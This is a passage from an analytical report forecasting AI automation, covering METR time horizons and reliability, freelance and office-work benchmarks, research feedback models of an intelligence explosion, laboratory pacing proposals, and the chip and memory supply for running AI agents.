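|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | About 40 hours | 2.1 | Mid-2027 | Early 2028 |
| 80% | 5 to 8 hours (estimate) | 4.4 to 5.1 | Spring 2028 | Mid to late 2029 |
| 99% | 2 to 35 minutes (estimate) | 8.2 to 12 | 2029 to 2030 | 2031 to 2033 |

METR does not publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could ruin the result. The two-minute figure comes from extending METR's curve for an AI whose 80% horizon is an eighth of its 50% horizon. The 35-minute figure comes from a simpler model that Ord proposed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). If an AI is equally likely to go wrong in every minute of a task, measured in the time a human would take, its success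 rate halves each time the task gets longer by a fixed amount, called the half-life. An AI with a half-life of 40 hours would succeed 99% of the time only on tasks of up to 35 minutes.

A model may complete half of all week-long tasks but be highly reliable only on tasks that take minutes. If the required success rate is 99% rather than 50%, AI reaches tasks that take a working month two to six years later, depending on the curve and the doubling time. The doubling time also matters more at higher success rates, because more doublings remain before AI reaches tasks of that length.

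If METR's measurements of the current horizon were ten times too high, the forecast dates would slip by 3.3 doublings, which is only a year at the recent pace. This small effect is why Kwa and colleagues were willing to extrapolate from an artificial set of tasks. In 2025 they expected the 50% horizon to reach one working month between mid-2028 and mid-2031, and the latest measurements suggest an earlier date.

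The table assumes that the horizons at every success rate grow at the same speed. Up to early 2025, the 50% and 80% horizons did have almost identical doubling times. The wider gap between them for Opus 4.6 suggests that horizons at higher success rates have since grown more slowly, in which case the lower rows are too optimistic.

### Freelance projects and office work

The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests AI agents on real projects that clients had paid freelancers to do. An agent succeeds on a project only if evaluators judge its work at least as good as the freelancer's.

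At launch, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported success rates of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. This is very fast progress, but GPT-6 Astra still failed on nearly four in five projects, despite having a time horizon of about a week on METR's tasks. A client who gave Fable 5.2 ten projects could expect about four good results and would have to check all ten to identify them.

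AI did well much sooner on GDPval, OpenAI's test of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in the nine largest sectors of the American economy. GPT-5.2 had matched industry experts on it by early 2026. *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (Somerstep, Guha and colleagues, 2026) contrasts GDPval's early results, in which AI beat experts more than half the time in some occupations, with the score of under 3% on the Remote Labor Index. It attributes the gap partly to each team having created its own tasks. Since both tests compare AI's work with a professional's, the choice of tasks probably explains most of the gap. A score on either test is therefore a poor estimate of the share of all work that AI can do.

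Epoch AI recently tested six AI models on its own staff's work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six, including the two in the title, met the standard Epoch sets for employees. These models are much newer than the one that matched experts on GDPval.

### Working without a colleague's knowledge

Such gaps arise partly because METR's tasks come with complete instructions. The people METR timed had little or no background on the project, like a new hire or a freelancer. Most employees, by contrast, know their firm's systems, remember past decisions and can ask colleagues.

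People work much faster on a project they already know. Kwa and colleagues compared people's times on real repairs to METR's own code, and outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who normally maintained it. AI did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, and worse than the maintainers' times would. If the same ratio holds elsewhere, an AI with a 40-hour horizon can do only tasks that take an established employee roughly two to eight hours.

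Figures from inside OpenAI, which the company published in November in *Research acceleration* (2026), fit this surprisingly well. Its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026). That would put the 50% horizon for OpenAI's own work at around two or three hours.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses data released by OpenAI and Google to calculate that the 80% horizon for real research work is about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. METR-style horizons inferred from the same models' scores on other benchmarks are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively.

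The comparison is not quite fair to METR, because those longer horizons are reconstructions rather than METR's own measurements. For September, the same method gives the best models an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, several times the five to eight hours estimated above for autumn. Naam also discusses the objection that some of the tasks employees give to an agent may be impossible. Still, real work is clearly much harder for AI than METR's tasks. Starting from 16 minutes instead of five to eight hours, AI would reach a working month at 80% success in mid-2029 at the recent doubling time, or in 2032 if the horizon doubled every seven months.

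### Work that is hard to check

Software scores most of METR's tasks, so those tasks need results that a program can check. This favors AI because companies train it with reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and the training process strengthens whatever led to success. That works well for code and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) explains that it is harder to apply when success is vague or takes a long time to show. One example is choosing a new research direction, and another is probably deciding what a warehouse should stock next year.

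METR's November update includes a few tasks of this kind. In one, AI models designed tests of AI for METR's research, and the staff considered none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR had earlier found that AI performance dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic scoring, which can miss problems such as code that passes every test but is too muddled for a colleague to build on.

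These tests also leave out physical work, which needs a robot as well as a capable model. METR found similar exponential growth in other kinds of mental work, though from very different starting points. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. An AI could therefore have a horizon of a month in programming but only minutes in another part of the same job.

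### Failures that nobody catches

Suppose the warehouse's shift planner spends an hour each day on the next day's schedule. An AI now drafts the schedule and gets four in five right. The planner needs 15 minutes to check each draft and an hour to redo a bad one, which averages 27 minutes a day. The AI saves more than half of the time the planner spent on scheduling, even though it produces one bad schedule a week on average.

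If the firm now dismisses the planner, nobody catches the bad schedules until pickers fail to turn up. Even at 99% reliability, this would happen on two or three mornings in a working year. The firm might accept that for shifts, but probably not for payroll or fire safety. An 80% success rate can therefore let AI take over most of the hours in a job, but removing the last person may require 99% or much higher.

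When OpenAI's agents succeeded at tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, they needed at least one human intervention more than half the time, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. A success rate that includes successes that needed human help overstates what the agents could do alone.

Many failures are in small details. Somerstep and colleagues tested Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open model, on almost 5,000 simulated office requests. In one, a manager wants a programming test for an employee, and the agent has to find the employee's record, check the leave balance, write the test and schedule it. The agent usually took the right steps in the right order, scoring 4.08 out of 5 on average. But it got only about 60% of the individual software commands right, and the right steps are little use if the test goes to the wrong employee.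 Help from a simulated user improved the overall workflow but made the details worse. Kimi K2.5 was behind the best models, and it also simulated the user and the software, so the exact figures may not carry over to real offices.

Rare failures matter less when people can predict them. METR found that GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of a little over two hours. On tasks of about that length, it always succeeded on roughly a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A manager who learns which tasks fall into the reliable third can stop checking them, even though the overall success rate is about half. Success also varied widely by type of work in OpenAI's results, where agents succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed on 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a finished model.

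This unevenness also makes METR's curves hard to interpret. Ord later dropped the half-life model after other analyses suggested that AI agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on. If so, they would complete very long tasks more often than that model predicts. But *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) argues that the success curves can't show whether this happens, because differences between tasks produce the same pattern.

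Suppose an AI has a half-life of one hour on half of its tasks and 100 hours on the other half. Its average success rate is 75% on one-hour tasks, 47% on ten-hour tasks and 44% on twenty-hour tasks. The curve flattens because nearly all the long tasks it completes are of the easier type, not because it becomes less likely to fail as a task goes on. An employer would therefore benefit from choosing the easier type of task, but not from making every task longer.

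### How quickly such gaps have closed

People who expect fast automation reply that AI has overcome similar weaknesses before, often sooner than expected. In January 2026 Cotra predicted that the best 50% horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, but by early March thought this was much too low. In February the second *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), described AI agents as reliable on some half-hour programming tasks, up from tasks of less than ten minutes a year earlier. By May the Mythos preview had an 80% horizon of three hours.

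AI has also improved at less tidy work. Kwa and colleagues scored METR's longer tasks for 16 kinds of "messiness", such as a changing environment or limited resources. AI did worse on the messier tasks but improved on them about as fast as on the others. AI's score on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in 13 months. Faisal reports that a year ago every model was "clearly below the bar" at designing tests for METR. Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar", though METR would still not use its designs.

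Naam disputes that the gap is closing. By Naam's estimate, OpenAI's 80% horizon on real work grew so slowly from June to October that the distance between it and the forecasts roughly tripled. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI's researchers have been giving agents more complex work as the agents improve, which could explain part of the slow growth, since harder tasks hold down the success rate. Measured success still rose in several difficulty categories between January and July.

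The evidence that AI will catch up is strongest for work that people can evaluate without too much effort or expense, which includes much of what freelancers sell. On that work, AI seems more likely to lag METR's trend by one to three years than to face a permanent barrier. For judgment that takes years to prove right or wrong, METR has only a handful of tasks and about a year of results, which is too little to estimate a doubling time.

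## Automated AI research and deliberate limits on the pace

AI has become good at some of the work of building AI. If better AI speeds up research, and faster research brings better AI sooner, then dates extrapolated from past doubling times will be too late. But this feedback could be weak, and AI might write nearly all of a laboratory's code without speeding up progress. Laboratories can also slow down on purpose, as Anthropic did on a small scale in 2026.

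### When research feedback accelerates progress

Economists often model the growth of knowledge with an equation that Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

growth rate of *A* = *θ* × *S*^*λ* × *A*^(−*β*)

Here *A* is the level of technology, *S* is research effort and *θ* is a constant. The exponent *λ* sets how much extra effort helps, and is usually below 1 because people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's research. If *λ* is 0.6, doubling the effort makes technology grow about 50% faster. The exponent *β* sets how quickly ideas become harder to find. If *β* is 0.5, each time technology doubles, growth from the same effort slows by about 30%.

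For AI, *A* can stand for efficiency, the amount of useful work an AI does per chip. Suppose a laboratory has a fixed number of chips and AI does all of its research. As Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains, the amount of AI labor is then the number of chips multiplied by efficiency. *S* therefore grows in proportion to *A*, and the equation becomes:

growth rate of *A* = constant × *A*^(*λ* − *β*)

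If *λ* is larger than *β*, progress accelerates, because each improvement adds more research labor than the next one requires. If *β* is larger, progress continues but slows. If they are equal, efficiency grows at a constant rate. This direct feedback is absent when humans do the research, because a better algorithm doesn't increase the number of human researchers.

Nobody can measure *λ* and *β* separately, but we can roughly estimate their ratio from past growth rates. When efficiency and research effort both grow at steady rates, the extra effort just offsets the growing difficulty of finding ideas, so *λ*/*β* equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, estimates that AI efficiency has improved about 2.5-fold a year while research staff at leading laboratories grew about 2.4-fold.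 As continuous growth rates these are 0.92 and 0.86, so the ratio is 1.07.

Tadepalli also lists earlier estimates from several kinds of software. The table shows what some of them would mean if *λ* were 0.6, AI did all the research and the first doubling of efficiency took six months.

| Source of estimate | *λ*/*β* | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
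| Computer chess | 0.83 | 9% longer | 7.6 years |
| No acceleration, for comparison | 1.00 | The same | 5 years |
| Tadepalli | 1.07 | 3% shorter | 4.4 years |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 8% shorter | 3.5 years |
| Language models | 1.89 | 18% shorter | 2.4 years |

Ten doublings make AI about a thousand times more efficient. A ratio just above 1 eventually leads to an explosion, but it shortens the time to the first thousandfold improvement by only about seven months.

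### How far to trust the ratio

Efficiency growth is the weakest estimate in the calculation. Tadepalli relies mainly on other researchers' estimate of how quickly the computing needed for a fixed score on a science test has fallen, which they inferred from the prices of open models over a short period. Plausible values range from about 1.5-fold to 7.5-fold a year. When Tadepalli ran simulations across the plausible range of every input, 49% of them produced a self-sustaining acceleration, though Tadepalli warns that this figure is not the probability of an explosion. The share was zero among the fifth of runs with the slowest efficiency growth and 85% among the fifth with the fastest.

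Staff numbers are also a crude measure of research effort, because laboratories have bought many more chips for experiments too. If total effort has grown faster than staff numbers, the true ratio is lower.

The computing power needed for experiments may also limit what a large AI workforce can achieve. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) treats research effort as a combination of thinking and computing power for experiments. If one can easily replace the other, a laboratory with many AI researchers can make up for scarce chips by choosing its experiments more carefully. If research needs the two in fixed proportions, most of the added researchers will have to wait for computing power. Published estimates of how easily the two can be substituted range from one extreme to the other, according to Tadepalli, whose own model leaves out experiments.

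The simple equation also assumes enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. Tadepalli notes that by this logic, some number of first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli's model therefore adds a second condition: the share of research tasks AI can do must grow fast enough. Otherwise the tasks left to people become the bottleneck, however efficiently AI does the rest.

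To estimate how fast that share grows, Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons. If research work is spread across short and long tasks in the same way as METR's test tasks, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work still left to people. On the central estimate, that is fast enough to meet the second condition, which requires a ratio of at least 1. The central estimate is 3.45, although the plausible range is 0.6 to 8.2. The result depends only on how fast the horizon grows, so it would be the same even if METR's horizons were several times too long for real work. It would change if horizons on real work were growing more slowly, as Naam argues they are at OpenAI.

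In the simple equation, any ratio above 1 makes *A* infinite on a particular date. Hardly anyone expects that to happen literally, and Ord shows that it also depends on the form of the equation. If growth followed *A* × log(*A*), for example, progress would be faster than exponential, but *A* would never become infinite. Ord also points to the generation time, which is the time between one AI and the improved AI it helps to build. Progress can approach a vertical line only if this time shrinks towards zero. If each generation takes at least a month to train, there can be at most twelve a year, however clever the AI doing the research.

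### How two models turn feedback into dates

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, asked how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them. The model's main inputs were the growth of computing power and software efficiency, and the amount of computing needed to train AGI, which Davidson estimated by comparison with the human brain. Computing power multiplied by software efficiency is called "effective compute". As it rises in the model, AI automates more tasks, including some in chip design and AI research, which makes effective compute rise faster.

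Davidson's model estimated when AGI would arrive and how long the transition would take. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, he expected it to take about three years to go from AI that could do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to AI that could do 100%, and he expected clearly superhuman AI within another year.

The length of the transition from 20% to full automation depends heavily on how much more effective compute full automation needs. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, the transition takes three years for a thousandfold gap and six for a millionfold gap. Nobody has a good way of measuring the gap in advance.

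The date depends more on how far away AGI is to begin with and on how quickly effective compute grows until then. Davidson's model originally gave 2040. Computing power and algorithms then improved faster than Davidson had assumed, and the AI Futures Project found that the same model gives the late 2020s or early 2030s when run with newer data.

The AI Futures Project's own model relies on measurements of what AI can already do instead of a comparison with the brain. Its inputs include computing power, staff, METR's time horizons and "research taste", the skill of choosing directions and experiments and learning from the results. The model estimates dates for three main stages, in which AI first replaces a company's programmers, then replaces its best researchers, and finally improves itself to the point of superintelligence.

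The original version's forecast for the first stage was extremely sensitive to whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the one before. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) notes that changing this setting alone could move the date for fully automated coding from 2028 to 2049. Its author thinks time horizon is too poorly defined to determine the right setting.

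In August the group added a method that avoids most of this problem (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). It starts with an estimate of how many times faster AI makes a company's programmers. Kokotajlo estimated a speedup of 2, expected the excess over 1 to double every five months, and assumed that AI could replace the programmers once the speedup reached about 20. That takes a little over four doublings, which gives a date of May 2028. If AI had made programmers only 4% faster in August, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly the lowest plausible figure, the date would be just under two years later. An error in the starting estimate therefore shifts the date much less than the old setting for time horizons could.

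Once AI does all the coding, experiments are the bottleneck, so the pace of progress depends mainly on research taste, which determines how much a laboratory learns from each experiment. If AI's taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find, each doubling of ability takes less time than the last. This comparison is much like the one between *λ* and *β*, and it is just as hard to settle from data. Lifland's forecast from December 2025 reflects that uncertainty, with a 30% chance that superintelligence would arrive within a year of fully automated coding and a 60% chance that it would arrive within three years. The August version also began to simulate the training of each new AI, which made very fast transitions less likely, as Ord's argument about generation time would suggest.

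### What the laboratories report

In October 2026 Google DeepMind said it saw no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, and the company's internal index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate.

Both could be true. Suppose coding takes up 30% of a research project and AI makes it ten times faster. The project then takes 73% as long as before, so research speeds up by a factor of 1.37. Even if coding took no time, the factor would be only 1.43.

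A month later, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Kavukcuoglu meant that AI helps scientists design, train and debug its successors. This may not be the reversal it seems. Ideas get harder to find, so a laboratory needs more and more research effort just to keep progress steady, and AI could be supplying a large part of that effort.

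Anthropic's figures are much higher. Lifland and colleagues report that its staff, surveyed in April, estimated that AI made them about four times as productive, up from 1.25 times seven months earlier. But people are poor judges of how much AI speeds them up. METR's study of programmers measured a speed-up of only 1.04 to 1.2 times, although METR thinks that was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. In its review of an earlier Anthropic report, METR (2026) concluded that a similar staff survey provided little evidence, partly because of its small sample and how it framed its questions. METR also criticized the report for overlooking that research could speed up substantially before AI fully automates it.

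In a May review of the evidence, *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd judged that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to cause a large acceleration. Claude Mythos's strong results might instead have come from an unusually large increase in computing power.

By the autumn the evidence was stronger. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because it was getting better at building the next generation of AI. METR estimated that Anthropic had doubled its pace, though METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues inferred from this that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7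 (2 to the power of 0.8). The same calculation gives 1.2 and 2.4 for the ends of METR's range.

OpenAI's figures are hard to compare with these because they measure how often its agents complete research tasks rather than how much faster the company is progressing. Anthropic has also sorted its research work into 378 kinds of task, weighted them by staff time and rated how far AI has automated each one. The full ratings would be a much better basis for a forecast, but Tadepalli notes that Anthropic has published only the totals.

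AI is probably speeding up research meaningfully at Anthropic, and perhaps by less at DeepMind, but that alone doesn't show that *λ* exceeds *β*. A laboratory could become 1.7 times as fast and then get no faster, because the next improvements are correspondingly harder to find. A speed-up that kept growing without more chips or staff would be better evidence, but the leading laboratories keep adding both.

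### Short delays

On November 30, Anthropic announced two small steps to slow its progress. It has delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. It will also wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research that makes future models more capable. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes a law requiring all frontier companies to observe a similar wait of 60 to 90 days.

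*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) uses the AI Futures model to estimate how long these steps would delay dangerous capabilities. The six-week delay postpones them by a median of only two to three days, although Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The laboratory's other research continues in the meantime, so the delayed run can presumably use better methods.

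A waiting period has more effect because it applies to every generation. Gould and Bostock (2026) also modeled a waiting period in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, using superintelligence as the milestone.

| Waiting period | Delay to automated AI research (Lifland) | Delay to automated white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
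| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | About 2 months, for 60 to 90 days | 3.5 to 5 months, for 60 to 90 days | 126 days |

Even after many generations of models, the total delay to superintelligence is only two to three times the length of a single wait. Gould and Bostock explain that this is because research continues during each wait with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one. These figures also depend on the waiting period staying in force throughout, but Anthropic has adopted the 14-day version as an experiment.

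Amodei has written that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risks. By these estimates, neither the company's own steps nor the proposed law would add that much time. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) calls the 14-day offer hopelessly inadequate. Häggström supposes that there might be six more generations of Claude between the start of the feedback loop and a critical level of ability. Even if each wait delayed progress by the full 14 days, the total delay would be only 84 days.

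### Agreed limits and longer pauses

On the day Amodei's second essay came out, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a different kind of limit. They want laboratories to agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, and to pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards are good enough, according to The Next Web's article *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Unlike a waiting period, which changes the speed of the loop, this would hold *A* at a fixed level until the safeguards were ready, which could take a month or ten years.

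Such a limit needs a measure of ability that everyone accepts. OpenAI suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. A limit based on perplexity would also push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, which can make an AI better at tasks without making it better at predicting text.

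The AI Futures Project would rather limit the computing power that companies use for AI research. This would reduce *S* directly, and such a limit is easier to define than a limit on ability. But if *λ* is 0.6, halving research effort slows progress by only about a third, so a cap would have to be severe to delay progress by several years.

Competition makes it hard for a company or country to adopt any of these limits alone. In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down by itself. It asks the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing automated AI development. A report summarized by Fudan University argues that a laboratory that paused alone would fall behind without making the world much safer. It proposes pausing only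 if laboratories in several countries stop together and can verify each other's pauses. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, made a similar complaint to Fortune (2026) about Anthropic's earlier slowdowns and called for "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

Amodei supports coordination but considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Lifland wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate with China. They disagree partly about how long it will take to make superintelligent AI safe. If a year or two is enough, the United States might be able to slow down for that long and still stay ahead of China. Lifland thinks it will take many years, far longer than the US lead, so a slowdown by the United States alone would end too early.

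In July the AI Futures Project proposed holding back superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). This is the longest delay under serious discussion, and it would be far larger than anything in the table. If the group is right about how soon superintelligence would otherwise arrive, the delay would add a decade or more, a bigger change than most technical disagreements about *λ* and *β* could make.

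Even if research paused, firms could go on adopting the AI that already exists, and many have barely started. Unless the agreement also covered chip factories, the stock of chips would keep growing too, and laboratories would resume training with much more computing power than they had when they stopped.

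## How fast artificial workers can be supplied: chips, electricity and robots

An artificial worker is an AI system or robot that does roughly the work of one full-time person. Even if a model could do every office job tomorrow, the number of chips available to run it would limit how many it could do at once. Robots have the same limit, and each one also has to be built. Existing chips could already run tens of millions of artificial workers for office work, but very few robots can do varied physical work.

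### Counting digital workers

For office work, the calculation is a division:

number of workers = computing power available for running models / computing power per worker

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* measures computing power in H100-equivalents, comparing each chip's top speed with that of Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* reports that the world had more than 15 million H100-equivalents by January 2026. Total capacity recently grew 2.6-fold in a year, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, so the stock is now probably around 40 million.

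The computing power needed per worker is much harder to estimate. The newsletter writer caseymilkweed roughly estimates in *Compute as People* that an H100 does an hour of expert work in half an hour, on tasks that models can already solve. At that rate, 40 million H100-equivalents could do 80 million hours of expert work every hour. Chips run all 168 hours of the week and a full-time employee works about 40, so this equals the labor of about 336 million people.

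Many of those chips are used for tasks other than running agents, including training new models. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20–30% of the world's AI computing power in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*. If a fifth of the chips ran agents, they would supply as many working hours as 67 million full-time workers. By comparison, the United States has about 100 million knowledge workers and the world has roughly a billion.

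Other ways of estimating the computing power per worker give very different answers. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* starts from the roughly 480,000 H100-equivalents that OpenAI was using to run models in 2025. It compares the number of tokens (the pieces of words that models read and write) those chips could process with the number a person gets through in a day of reading, thinking and writing. That gives about 7 million workers. Comparing the chips' computing power with that of the human brain gives only 100,000.

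| Basis of estimate | Workers per H100-equivalent | Workers if a fifth of 40 million run agents |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, tokens | 15 | 117 million |
| caseymilkweed, prices and running costs | 8 | 67 million |
| Epoch AI, human brain | 0.2 | 1.7 million |

The brain comparison is the least convincing, since a model need not use as many operations as a brain does for the same work. But the token comparison probably underestimates how much computing today's agents need, because they reread long files at every step and write a lot that nobody uses.

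A more direct method is to estimate how many agents a chip can run at once. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimated how many AI chips manufacturers could build with the high-bandwidth memory shipped from 2025 through 2027. This fast memory sits beside the processor and is currently the scarcest part. Those chips could run 33 to 171 million agents at once using the most capable models, which would work as many hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper open model, the figure is 8 billion. If only a fifth of the chips ran the most capable models, their agents would still work as many hours as 28 to 140 million full-time employees.

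These figures are in hours, and an hour of an agent's work can be worth much more or much less than an hour of a person's. 01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) counted only 6.8 million digital employees worldwide in March, but estimated that they could write as much code and as many documents as 68 to 680 million people. Agents have no such advantage when clicking through ordinary office software. On OSWorld, a test of this kind of work, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded about as often as people did, but agents need 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps.

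The supply of artificial workers is growing faster than the stock of chips. Epoch AI found that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. At 4.6-fold a year, 67 million workers would become a billion in about 21 months, by the autumn of 2028. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) put the growth of the "AI population" at 25-fold a year, by multiplying 2.5-fold growth in chips by a tenfold yearly fall in the cost of running a model of given ability. That would be right if everyone kept using models of the same ability. But many users switch to a better model that needs more computing power as soon as one comes out, so the number of agents grows more slowly while their ability rises.

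### What a finished task costs

An employer cares about the cost of a good result, which includes the failed attempts and the time someone spends finding them. If the AI tries again after every failure, the average cost is:

cost per good result = (cost of an attempt + cost of checking it) / success rate

Suppose a task takes an analyst eight hours at $50 an hour, for a total of $400. Checking an AI's version takes the analyst one hour, or $50. The cost of the AI's attempt varies widely. Some of Apple's software engineers reportedly may use up to $300 of tokens a day, according to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), but an analyst's task with less material for the AI to read might need only $20 of tokens.

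| Cost of an attempt | Success rate | Cost per good result |
|---|---|---|
| $300 | 50% | $700 |
| $300 | 80% | $438 |
| $20 | 10% | $700 |
| $20 | 50% | $140 |
| $20 | 80% | $88 |
| Free | 50% | $100 |

At $20 an attempt, the AI is much cheaper than the analyst even if it fails half the time, but at $300 an attempt it costs more than the analyst even if it succeeds four times in five. When attempts are cheap, most of the cost is the analyst's time spent checking the work, so making the AI free would only cut the cost of the task from $140 to $100.

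The formula assumes that a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first. But models fail some tasks every time, as METR found with GPT-5, and retrying those tasks would waste money. If the analyst redoes every failure by hand, the cost of the task rises from $140 to $270. That still saves a third, though a firm might have other reasons to put off the purchase.

Making the AI reliable enough to skip the checking can also be expensive. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) models this for visual tasks, such as inspecting products. Each improvement in accuracy takes more data and computing power than the last, so the cheapest choice is often to let AI do part of a task and leave the hard cases to people. When each firm builds its own system, automation is worthwhile in the model for work that accounts for only about 11% of the pay for such tasks.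 The share rises sharply when many firms split the cost of developing one system. Many firms already share the same language models, so 11% is probably far too low for office work, but the last few points of accuracy are likely to remain expensive there too.

### Falling prices and rising bills

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports that the price of a fixed level of AI ability has fallen about 13-fold a year. The estimate is based on the cheapest model that could reach a given score on each of five tests of mathematics, science and games. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question. The price of reaching a score falls fastest just after a model first reaches it, at 66%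 a quarter, and about half as fast two years later.

If that rate held for real work, an AI that cost ten times a person's wage to do a job would match the wage in about 11 months. Cost would then delay the replacement of office workers by about a year, and forecasts of when AI will be able to do the work differ by much more than that.

Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found a much slower fall, with the prices that companies post for their models roughly halving in a year after adjusting for quality. The difference is probably due largely to Zhu following posted prices across the whole market, whereas Roodman and Bye picked the cheapest model for each score. Zhu's result also depends heavily on the choice of tests. The estimated yearly rate changed by two thirds when Zhu left out tests whose questions may have leaked into training data.

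Zhu also found that the price per completed task had stopped falling, because newer models "reason" at length before they answer. If the price of a token halves but a model uses three times as many tokens, the bill rises by half. Companies may also charge extra for a new ability until competitors catch up. Employers therefore get the steep discounts if an older model can do their work, but may pay more every year if they need the newest one.

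Mira, a reader commenting on Roodman and Bye's article, expects the price of finished, checked work to fall much more slowly than 13-fold a year, because that price includes retries and a person's approval. In the example above, a 13-fold cut in the price of a $300 attempt lowers the cost per good result from $700 to $146, but a second 13-fold cut lowers it only to $104. Another commenter, Nils Lehr, points out that AI companies have been selling at a loss, so investors' money may account for part of the fall in prices, and that part could reverse.

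### Memory, factories and power

Demand for tokens seems to be growing about tenfold a year, but Epoch AI estimated in May that the capacity to serve a fixed model was growing 3.4-fold a year. It expected a shortage that would raise the price of the best models and push everyday users towards smaller ones. The demand estimate is rough because it relies on indirect evidence such as Google's token counts, which leave out model size.

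Shortages have shifted from one part of the AI chip supply chain to another. The first big one, from late 2024 to early 2025, was in advanced packaging, the step that joins processors and memory into a single unit, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer*. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC has since expanded quickly, and Tom's Hardware's *A deeper look at the tightened chipmaking supply chain* cites projections that its packaging capacity would grow from 75,000 wafers a month in 2025 to at least 120,000 by the end of 2026. TechSoda's *The real bottleneck in AI chips isn't capacity* reports that the gap between supply and demand should shrink from about 20% to 10% over the same year. But the shortage has spread to the most advanced processors, according to TrendForce's *AI Competition Turns into a Supply Chain Arms Race* (2026).

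AI companies should find it easier to get more processors than more memory. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90% of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory in 2025, but only about 12% of its most advanced processor production. AI companies can therefore get more processors by outbidding the makers of phones and laptops. They have hardly anyone left to outbid for high-bandwidth memory, so manufacturers have to convert or build factories, which takes time. TSMC started building its first Arizona factory in 2021 and began mass production there in late 2024.

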